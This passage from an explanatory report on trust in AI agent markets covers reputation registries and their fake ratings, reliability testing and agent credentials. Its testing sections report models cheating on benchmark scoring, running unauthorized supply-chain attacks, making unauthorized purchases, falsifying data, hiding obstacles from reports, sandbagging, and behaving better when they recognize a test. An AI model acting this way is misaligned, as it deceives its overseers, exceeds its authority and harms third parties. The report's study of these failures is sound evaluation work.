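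But a challenge in the simulation always reveals the truth, while in a real market someone has to decide whether misconduct occurred, which is one of the hardest parts of using deposits. Friedman and Resnick saw this as the main disadvantage of deposits compared with entry fees, which don't require a central authority to judge anyone's conduct. ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard that Gatta and colleagues discuss, gives a similar role to an evaluator, who decides whether the agent gets paid for a job or the client gets a refund.

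Whoever judges the claims can be wrong or corrupt. If the judge upholds only 80% of valid claims against the buying firm, the deposit has to rise from $4,044 to about $5,055 to have the same effect. A larger deposit also gives a dishonest operator more reason to bribe the judge. If the deposit goes to the client, as in Lei and colleagues' market, clients may have a reason to make false accusations.

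Some kinds of misconduct are also much easier to prove than others. If the firm disappears with $5,000, its clients can show that they paid and received nothing. But small overpayments are hard to notice, so a firm that slightly overpays a supplier in return for a secret kickback may keep both its deposit and its good reputation.

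## Do today's public reputation registries for agents work?

Public reputation registries work as directories that anyone can read and add to, but their ratings are poor evidence of how reliable an agent is. On ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for finding and assessing agents, a fake rating costs a few cents or less, and most ratings come from groups of accounts that appear to be linked.

### What ERC-8004 records

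ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It describes three registries, each a public list kept on a blockchain. The identity registry gives every agent a number and a link to a registration file, which can list what the agent does, where to reach it and how to pay it. The number is a token that the owner can sell. The ratings stay attached to the token, so the buyer also gets the agent's reputation.

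Each feedback entry in the reputation registry contains the agent's number, the reviewer's account address, a value and up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". It can also link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. A reviewer can withdraw an entry and anyone can reply to it, but nobody can erase it. An operator therefore can't delete reports of its agent's failures, as it could if it kept the record itself.

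The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating a calculation. It had not launched on any of the three blockchains that researchers examined up to May 2026.

The reputation software accepts ratings from anyone except the agent's owner and accounts the owner has authorized to manage the agent. An owner can easily get around this by opening a new account. An earlier version of Ethereum's standard required an agent to sign a permission before a customer could rate it. That would have kept out strangers, but it also let agents choose their reviewers, and according to the standard itself, fake ratings would still be possible. The current version has no such step, according to the developer guide from Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registries.

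### Empty registrations

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
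| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Entries from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those entries | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few of the registrations lead to an agent that anyone could hire. Xiong and colleagues call the listed services "live" in their summary, but they counted what the files declared, so some of these agents may not respond. They may also have missed working agents, because they rejected any file without the standard's exact format label.

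The number of registrations is a poor guide to the number of working agents. An empty registration isn't necessarily fake, since someone may reserve a number before building an agent, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of all registered agents. The same template description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

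### How to spot a linked reviewer

A new account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, so someone usually has to send it money before it can leave a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's first funds came from. They flagged two reviewers as Sybils, meaning identities that one party probably controls, if both were first funded by the same account, directly or through a chain of other accounts.

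This method can flag honest people. Customers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may share a first funder without knowing one another. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, but they don't describe a similar exclusion for exchanges. The method can also miss fakes, because an operator can fund each account from a different source or through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 reviewers. Each gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 never made another transaction.

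The largest flagged groups don't behave like independent customers either. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 entries, an average of 70 entries for each agent they rated. Almost three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70 out of 100, an unlikely choice for someone trying to promote an agent. These accounts may have been running automated tests or generating activity for some other reason, but that doesn't make their scores any more useful to a customer.

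The effect on scores also varied by blockchain. Among agents on BNB Smart Chain with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings typically lowered the average score by 9 points. On Ethereum, they typically raised it by 11 points, and by 16 points for agents with a valid file and a listed service, the agents a customer would be most likely to hire.

On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, a count that doesn't depend on the flags. It is hard to see how so many reviewers could have hired agents whose registrations included no description of what they did or how to reach them.

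### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a customer can rely on it, and found that ERC-8004's ratings meet none of them.

Ratings can be meaningfully averaged only if they measure the same thing on the same scale, but ERC-8004 lets reviewers record almost any number. In examples from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, 89 means that 89% of requests succeeded, while 560 can mean a response time of 560 milliseconds or revenue of $560. Comparing ratings under a single label helps only if reviewers use that label consistently. Among 19 Ethereum entries labelled "review", the median score was 4, but a quarter of the scores were 86 or higher. Some reviewers were apparently giving stars out of five and others marks out of 100, so a five-star review could be mistaken for a score of 5%.

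A few entries should not be able to change the score much. With a simple average, one entry can move it anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating can change the average to any target t if its value is:

(n + 1) × t − n × m

Because the registry accepts ratings above 100 and below zero, a single entry can drastically change an agent's average. If an agent has ten ratings that average 60, one entry of 390 raises the average to 90. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would have reduced that to zero. If the registry rejected values above 100, the agent with ten ratings would need 30 perfect ratings to reach 90. But most real agents have so few ratings that this limit would hardly protect them. Xiong and colleagues found that one extra perfect rating was enough to bring the typical agent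 to 90.

One recommendation is to use the median rating as an agent's score, because someone then has to control about half the ratings to control the score. This is better, but rated agents on Ethereum had only two entries each on average. Three fake entries would outnumber those and cost about 17 cents in total.

Each rating also has to come from a real transaction. Between 98.7% and 100% of entries on the three blockchains had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the kind used by x402, a system for small automatic payments over the web. Those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, but customers can't tell from the registry which ones did.

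Individual entries can be just as uninformative. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an agent on Base with a score of 100 for privacy and the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." Quicknode also shows a different agent on Ethereum receiving the same score and comment a day later. The comment is about the standard and mentions nothing either agent did.

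Finally, faking a score has to cost more than the faker can gain. The median cost of adding an entry was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. On Base, agents with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a fake rating. This comparison doesn't show that fraud was profitable, because both amounts are tiny and an agent's income isn't the same as what a cheat could gain. The low cost of faking would matter much more if larger payments depended on the ratings. Perfect ratings from 1,000 independent jobs would be good evidence of a failure rate below 0.3%, but anyone can create 1,000 fake ones on Base for about $2.70. A cheat could use them to win a $500 order, or to rebuild a reputation after abandoning an old identity.

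### Do other studies disagree?

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, reports a more encouraging result. On Ethereum, up to 9 June 2026, agents with more blockchain activity tended to have higher reputations, after some adjustments. OB-David suggests this is probably because busier agents have more chances to receive feedback.

This doesn't conflict with Xiong and colleagues' findings. Activity and reputation would rise together in an honest market, but also if operators were creating activity and ratings for their own agents. OB-David also found that about 95% of agents had no clients on record and that agents rarely rated one another.

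Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, studied the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, using data up to 9 April. Only 67 (0.7%) listed a service, compared with the 3% that Xiong and colleagues found. The sample may explain the difference. Ethereum had more than 13,000 registrations on its first day, and the first 10,000 agents probably include many that people registered in bulk and then left unused. Of the 628 agents with feedback, only 18 had it from more than one reviewer. A single reviewer wrote 65.8% of all the entries, so even if that reviewer was honest, customers were mostly reading one party's opinion.

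People replying to OB-David pointed out that most of what agents do never appears on a blockchain, so a lack of ratings doesn't show that agents aren't working or aren't trusted. This is a reasonable objection to using the registry to measure the whole market. OB-David added that high fees discourage people from using Ethereum and that Base has far more feedback. But flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the entries on Base, so the extra volume is weak evidence of real customers.

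None of the three studies tested whether highly rated agents went on to do better work. The closest evidence is Xiong and colleagues' comparison of agents that said they were registered on more than one blockchain. If ratings measured quality, the same agent should get similar ratings on each. For the 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05, too weak for a customer to predict one from the other. However, nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to compare, and reviewers on the two blockchains often rate different things.

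*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's separate identities so that its reputation can carry over from one blockchain to another. Xiong and colleagues would first make the ratings on each blockchain more reliable, because otherwise fake ratings from the blockchain with the weakest system would spread to the rest.

### The defence: scoring happens elsewhere

ERC-8004's designers never claimed that a raw average was safe to use. Ethereum's first draft of the standard, from August 2025, said that scoring would "likely occur off-chain", meaning in software outside the registry. A later version acknowledges that fake reviewers can still inflate an agent's reputation, and describes the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format so that others can filter them. Anyone who asks the deployed registry for an average has to list the reviewers to include. Docs.rs'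 *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library that reads the registry, says this requirement is meant to prevent Sybil attacks.

This is a fair reply to anyone who expected the registry itself to produce a trustworthy score. But filtering can only select from existing ratings, and when Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no ratings left. They also found that the systems for rating reviewers, which the designers had expected others to build, did not exist yet.

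A few projects filter the ratings for their own purposes. Quicknode's website ignores withdrawn entries, scores outside the range 0 to 100 and labels it hasn't approved. This removes a rating of −155,000 but not a fake 100. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) describes a format for ratings and a trusted set of reviewers whose feedback the project counts. This could work well if the project chooses honest reviewers, but users then have to trust its judgement. The public registry still has an advantage over a private one, because several companies can filter the same ratings and customers can compare the results.

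The small manufacturer could make its own list of raters from the companies it already deals with. When considering a new agent that sells gloves, it could ask for ratings only from those companies. If none of them has rated the agent, the manufacturer should treat the agent as having no record, even if strangers have given it 1,000 perfect scores.

Some developers use the registry but don't rely on it to set how much an agent can spend. One participant in Ethereum's discussion thread about the standard called leaving enforcement out "a correct design choice". In the same thread, the developers of OmniClaw, a payment tool for agents, explain that it looks up identities and reputations in the registry, while separate software that the agent can't bypass applies spending limits. Those limits can hold even if the ratings are fake.

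### Would proof of payment help?

Xiong and colleagues recommend linking each rating to a payment or a completed task that the registry can verify. Reviewers can currently claim to have paid without anyone checking. On Base, 770 entries included a claimed proof of payment, and 92.6% of these came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among entries with no evidence.

If the registry checked that a reviewer had paid the agent's registered account before leaving a rating, it would reject almost all the payments that reviewers cite now. Of 669 entries on Base with a traceable x402 payment reference, 668 pointed to a marketplace's shared escrow account, which holds the money until the job is done. The marketplace then pays agents at addresses other than the ones in the registry. For the check to work, the marketplace would have to confirm which agent received each payment.

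Even a verified payment doesn't prove that the customer was independent. An operator can open an account, pay its own agent $5, leave a perfect rating and keep the $5. That payment is also an on-chain transaction, which undermines a claim AgentBond's developer made in Ethereum's thread: "You can't fake this because every data point is an on-chain transaction." AgentBond calculates reputation from completed payments and lost deposits.

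Payments deter fake ratings only to the extent that the operator can't get the money back. If a marketplace keeps 10% of each payment, 100 fake $5 purchases cost the operator $50, whereas 100 ratings without purchases cost 27 cents on Base. The commission would stop a lot of casual fraud, but it might not stop an operator who hopes to steal $5,000. Even if the registry gave more weight to larger purchases, faking $5,000 of business would cost only $500 at the same commission.

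Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder. This would have reduced the effect of the groups they found, but operators who knew about the rule could fund their accounts separately. Xiong and colleagues leave testing against people who adapt to such defences for future work.

### Separate records and stronger checks

AgentReputation, the system from Chishti and colleagues, keeps a separate record for each type of work. It relies on people or programs that check the work, rather than on anyone who wants to leave a rating. Each entry records the agent, the task, the method and strength of the check, the result, the date and any later dispute. A review by an expert who looks for flaws counts for more than an automated test. If the evidence about an agent is weak, the system can refuse it the job or require a larger deposit.

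This would address the problem of mixed scales and make each entry more informative. It wouldn't remove the problem of fake identities, because an operator could pose as a checker or bribe one. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning checkers at random and having others repeat important checks. That works only if most of the available checkers are honest, so someone has to stop one operator from registering hundreds of them.

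Nobody has yet tested the AgentReputation design on a working market, and Chishti and colleagues leave open how to measure the strength of a check and how new agents should get their first jobs. Strong checks may also cost too much for small tasks. A $200 expert review would make sense before trusting an agent with software that controls $10 million, but not for an $84 order of gloves.

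## What can testing show about an agent with no history?

Testing can show which tasks a new agent can do, how consistently it does them, and how it reacts to situations the tester sets up. Test results are weaker evidence of how the agent will behave with real money, partly because recent models often recognize a test.

To evaluate an agent before deployment, a tester writes a set of tasks, decides what counts as success, and runs the agent on every task with tools that respond like the real ones. The small manufacturer could replay 200 of last year's orders against saved copies of sellers' pages, then compare what the agent tried to buy with what the factory needed. Running each order five times would produce 1,000 results before the agent had spent any money.

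### Average success and consistency

Suppose the purchasing agent succeeds in 90% of its test runs. If every run has the same independent chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is:

0.9^8 ≈ 43%

A company that gives this agent eight orders a day will have at least one failure on most days. Researchers write the chance that all eight attempts succeed as pass^8. It is easy to confuse with pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which for the same agent is almost 100%. Pass@8 makes sense for a programmer who can try eight versions of some code and keep the one that works, but not for a company placing orders, which can't place eight and keep only the best.

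The same average can also describe different agents. One agent might have a 90% chance of success on every type of order. Another might always succeed on nine types and always fail on the tenth, such as orders that need a deposit. If the company picks a type at random and repeats it eight times, the first agent has a 43% chance of getting all eight right and the second has a 90% chance. The second agent is easier to work with, because a clerk can take over the orders that need deposits. The company can't tell the two agents apart if it runs each task only once.

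Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times and averaging the following score over all tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The first agent's true score is 0.64 and the second's is 1. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the average success rate. It also needs many runs per task. With five, the first agent has a 59% chance of succeeding every time on a given task and so appearing perfectly consistent.

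### What the reliability tests found

Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures that Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. One set of 165 tasks involved web research and work with files. The other set had 26 airline customer service tasks, in which the agent could issue refunds and change bookings.

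| Property | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task and compared results, steps and costs | Low for all models, including the newest |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with failed tools and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Newer models' confidence was closer to their average success, but often no better at picking out failures |
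| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though the models became much more accurate. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and very little on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

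The result on confidence matters to anyone who plans to review only the doubtful orders. If an agent reports 90% confidence on every order and gets 90% of them right, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but its reports don't help a clerk decide which orders to check.

The researchers used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. They also left out deliberate attacks, so a model could do well on all 12 measures and still follow instructions planted by a hostile seller. Marking can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and agents could lose marks for correct answers.

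Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It also recommends testing how well a system recovers, including how long it takes to detect and repair a failure. For a purchasing agent, this could mean testing whether the company can cancel a mistaken order before the seller ships it.

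### How long a task can the agent handle?

METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the method. The model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and the researchers estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may work much faster.

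On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Asking for four successes in five instead of one in two therefore made the tasks it could handle almost 11 times shorter. If success falls with task length along a standard logistic curve, these two figures imply:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / 289)^0.585)

Here t is the length of the task in minutes. The curve gives a horizon of about seven minutes at 90% success and seven seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is extrapolated too far beyond what the tasks can measure to be taken literally, but it shows why a horizon of several hours offers little reassurance to a company that needs 99 good orders out of 100.

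In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer set of tasks and got three very different answers, depending on how it counted cheating:

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

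In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its early submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. But the cheating is useful evidence, because if the manufacturer judged a purchasing agent by the savings the agent reported, it would want to know that the underlying model tended to exploit the scoring.

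### Testing conduct

Other tests directly measure whether an agent stays within its instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published one such comparison on 28 September 2026. It tested whether OpenAI models would attack outside targets without being asked. AISI gave the models hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed.

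In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol carried a supply chain attack through to the end in 6.3% of its runs, while a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These attacks were attempts to tamper with software that other people rely on. GPT-5.5 never completed one, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Language models simulated all the responses, so the attacks reached no real systems, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity.

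Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. An operator who relies on an agent to check before doing something risky should also test what the agent does when it asks and no person answers.

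The rates depend heavily on the instructions. When AISI changed them to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to two in 500. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published before AISI's post, gives Astra's rate as 12% (60 attacks in 499 runs) rather than 29.2%, possibly from a different set of runs. The comparison between models is more informative than either percentage, because the models faced similar temptations. Neither percentage predicts how often Astra would do this at work.

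OpenAI's own tests nevertheless rank Astra and Sol the other way round. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI says Astra's training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, which may have taught it to avoid this kind of shortcut without teaching it to leave outside targets alone. A single score for conduct would hide that a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another.

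A third test is closer to the work of a purchasing agent. OpenAI placed the models in simulated office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted how often they made transactions without authorization:

| Model | Without a confirmation policy | With the policy that users get by default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy is a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. It removed most of the difference between the two models, so a company that tests a bare model may learn little about the agent it will use. The tasks were designed to cause mistakes, so everyday rates should be lower. But 4.3% would still be a lot of unauthorized purchases, which is a good reason to keep the spending cap.

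Tests can also stop a release before it harms customers. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release that model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult work, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. A test that measured only average success would reward the persistence and could miss that risk.

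Neither report gives the failure rates, so a buyer can't tell where OpenAI set its standard or how far the model fell below it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents a later successor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. However, they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

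### When the model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested. Researchers usually look for it in the model's written reasoning, where the model may remark that a situation seems artificial. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported evidence that this awareness changes behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions against their instructions when they were aware of a test than when they weren't.

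Awareness has since become more common. Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and found signs of it in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The figure was 50.6% at Astra's highest reasoning setting. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness.

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that because Astra was so aware of being tested, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

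A simple calculation shows how awareness weakens the inference from a test to deployment. If a model recognizes the test in a fraction a of runs, then:

failure rate in the test = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

For real work, the failure rate that usually matters is the rate in runs the agent doesn't recognize as tests. Suppose the purchasing agent makes an unauthorized purchase in 1% of test runs, but never when it recognizes the test. Its rate in real work is then 2% if it recognizes half the runs, and 10% if it recognizes 90% of them. The same problem applies to a test with no failures. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is normally 0.3%, but if the agent recognized all but 100 of those runs, the bound is 3%. If it recognized every run, the test puts no bound on its failure rate in real work, however many runs there are.

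If a tester discards the runs in which the model mentions a test, the remaining runs may still include some in which it recognized the test without writing that down. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Discarding runs could also remove the situations most likely to lead an agent to misbehave, because those may look the most artificial.

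Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and it may have attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake. AISI doesn't know how much this affected the results. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their permitted limits. An agent that will misbehave in a simulation is dangerous if it can mistake a real shop for a simulated one.

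OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by building a test from real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees, cut each conversation off at a certain point and had each model write the next turn. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. Astra still showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. In the tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on coding tasks at OpenAI, though each test covered only one turn and the monitor could miss misbehaviour.

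A model's awareness that it is being tested is less of a problem for tests of ability, since it doesn't give the model skills it lacks. A model that finds the right gloves in 95 of 100 simulated searches has shown that it can find them, unless it cheated. A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when told to. But a company choosing a purchasing agent has more reason to worry about an agent that seems more capable than it is.

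METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

### Tests compared with field records

Tests have trouble imitating the real sellers and real money behind a field record. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its most demanding hacking test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no real users, no cloud services and nobody responding to the intrusion. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Connecting a test to real systems can make it more realistic, but it can also cause real damage. AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during a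 routine cybersecurity evaluation.

Tests are much better at covering known but rare dangers. The manufacturer might meet 20 manipulative sellers in 1,000 real orders, but it can put one in every simulated order. It would still need field data to know how often such sellers appear, and therefore how much they raise the agent's overall failure rate. Testers also have to think of a danger before they can simulate it. AISI based its test of Astra on earlier incidents, and says that finding new kinds of failure remains unsolved.

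Building a test usually costs more than running it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a typical run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took about 15 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which would cost roughly $2,000 at that rate. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, so even an expensive test can quickly become too easy to separate the best models. A field record costs almost nothing extra to collect, because the agent is already working, but the operator and its counterparties bear the losses from every failure.

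Test results are comparable because the tester controls the conditions. Two agents can face the same sellers, prices and tricks, whereas in the field one may have easier customers. But a vendor can pick the tests its agent does well on, or train the agent on similar tasks. Outside testers may also depend on the developer. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR needed the company's approval before publishing its evaluation. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

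The manufacturer can avoid some of these problems by writing its own test based on its old orders. Those orders are private, so the vendor is unlikely to have trained the agent on them. The test can use the same instructions and tools the agent will have at work. It should include some sellers who lie, some orders the agent ought to refuse, and some requests for approval that nobody answers. The agent may still notice that the shop is fake.

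## What do an agent's credentials prove?

A valid credential proves that a particular issuer signed a particular statement about an agent, and that nobody has changed the statement since. It doesn't prove that the statement is true, and even a true statement may not cover what a counterparty needs to know.

Suppose a packaging supplier gets a $3,000 order from an agent it has never dealt with. The agent could show credentials for four kinds of claim:

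| Claim | Who could know | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which operator runs the agent | Whoever checked the operator's identity | The operator never approved this order |
| Who authorized it to act, and for what | The operator or user who gave permission | The agent is bad at buying |
| What it has passed tests for | The tester | A fraudster is running it |
| How it has behaved | Marketplaces and past customers | The record comes from different work |

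Each claim can be true while the others are false. A manufacturer's own agent may place an order when the manager only asked it to compare prices. A manager may authorize an agent that keeps buying the wrong boxes. A fraudster can run a model that passed every test. An agent with 1,000 clean orders for one company isn't thereby entitled to spend another company's money. A record depends on identity in one way, because the supplier has to know that it belongs to this agent, but the supplier doesn't need the operator's legal name for that.

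Proof that an agent has permission to act doesn't show that it will act in its user's interest either. A 2026 issue brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, warns that developers and deployers may steer agents to put the companies' interests ahead of the user's, and that no rule requires them to disclose such conflicts. A purchasing agent could have the manufacturer's signed permission and still favour sellers that pay the agent's vendor.

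### A signed web request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for automated programs to identify themselves to websites. Programs usually identify themselves by a name, which anyone can copy, or a network address, which several services may share. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

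The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a standard address on its website. When the agent asks the packaging supplier for a price list, it adds that address, an identifier for the key, an expiry time and a signature to the request. The supplier's website fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and rebuilds the text the agent should have signed. If the signature matches that text and the public key, someone holding the private key must have produced it. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) explains how Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, runs these checks for them.

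The supplier can recognize the address next time and keep its own record of how that customer behaves. Meunier and Major list this continuity as one of the protocol's two objectives. They also state that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. The signature connects the request to a web address, and someone still has to connect the address to a company. If a vendor hosts purchasing agents for thousands of manufacturers, the address may well be the vendor's rather than the manufacturer's.

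A signature may also cover very little of the request. Cloudflare's sample signature covers the website's name and the key's address, and lasts just over three hours. Meunier and Major warn that anyone who sees such a request can reuse its signature on the same site, with different contents, until it expires. Someone who captured the request for a price list could attach its signature to an order for 500 boxes. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and a digital fingerprint of the contents, but the draft makes both optional. Encryption makes requests hard to capture in transit, but companies that relay a website's traffic can still see them.

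Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. The draft has no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove it from the published list, and websites will keep accepting the key until they refresh their saved copies of the list. With the settings in the draft's example, that takes up to 24 hours. If the operator needs three days to notice the theft, the thief has up to four days to place orders.

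A dishonest operator can abandon its web address and set up another, so it doesn't need to steal anything. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognize them.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* makes a stronger claim about a similar system, telling merchants that a valid signature ensures that the agent "comes from a trustworthy source". The signature alone can't establish that. Whether the source is trustworthy depends on how well Visa checked the agent before approving it, so a merchant would need to know what Visa checked. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is a draft format in which agents publish their own identity and purpose. A signature can show who wrote such a description, but not whether it is true.

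### Carrying proof of past work

A seller's agent could also carry signed proof of its record from one marketplace to another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with verifiable credentials, which are digital equivalents of licences and certificates. An issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it.

Suppose a marketplace signs a statement that a glove seller's agent completed 412 of 415 orders between January and June, and the agent stores this credential. When the manufacturer's agent considers buying from the seller, it asks for the credential and checks the marketplace's signature, the expiry date and whether the marketplace has revoked it. It should also ask the seller's agent to sign a fresh message with the key named in the credential, because otherwise any agent could present a copy. If these checks succeed,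 the buyer knows that the marketplace made the statement about this seller. Tomašev and colleagues add that the buyer should trust the statement only if it trusts the marketplace.

The holder of a set of credentials chooses which ones to show. If the marketplace issued a separate credential for every completed order, the seller could present 412 successes whether it had failed three times or 300 times. A single credential that covers the whole period and states the total number of orders prevents this. The seller could still withhold the credential for a bad period, so the buyer should ask for records without gaps in the dates.

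Revocation is difficult for a different reason. If the seller begins cheating in July, the statement about January to June is still true. The marketplace could revoke the credential anyway as a warning, but that would protect only buyers who check for revocations. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators might also revoke the credentials of bad actors, and perhaps make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

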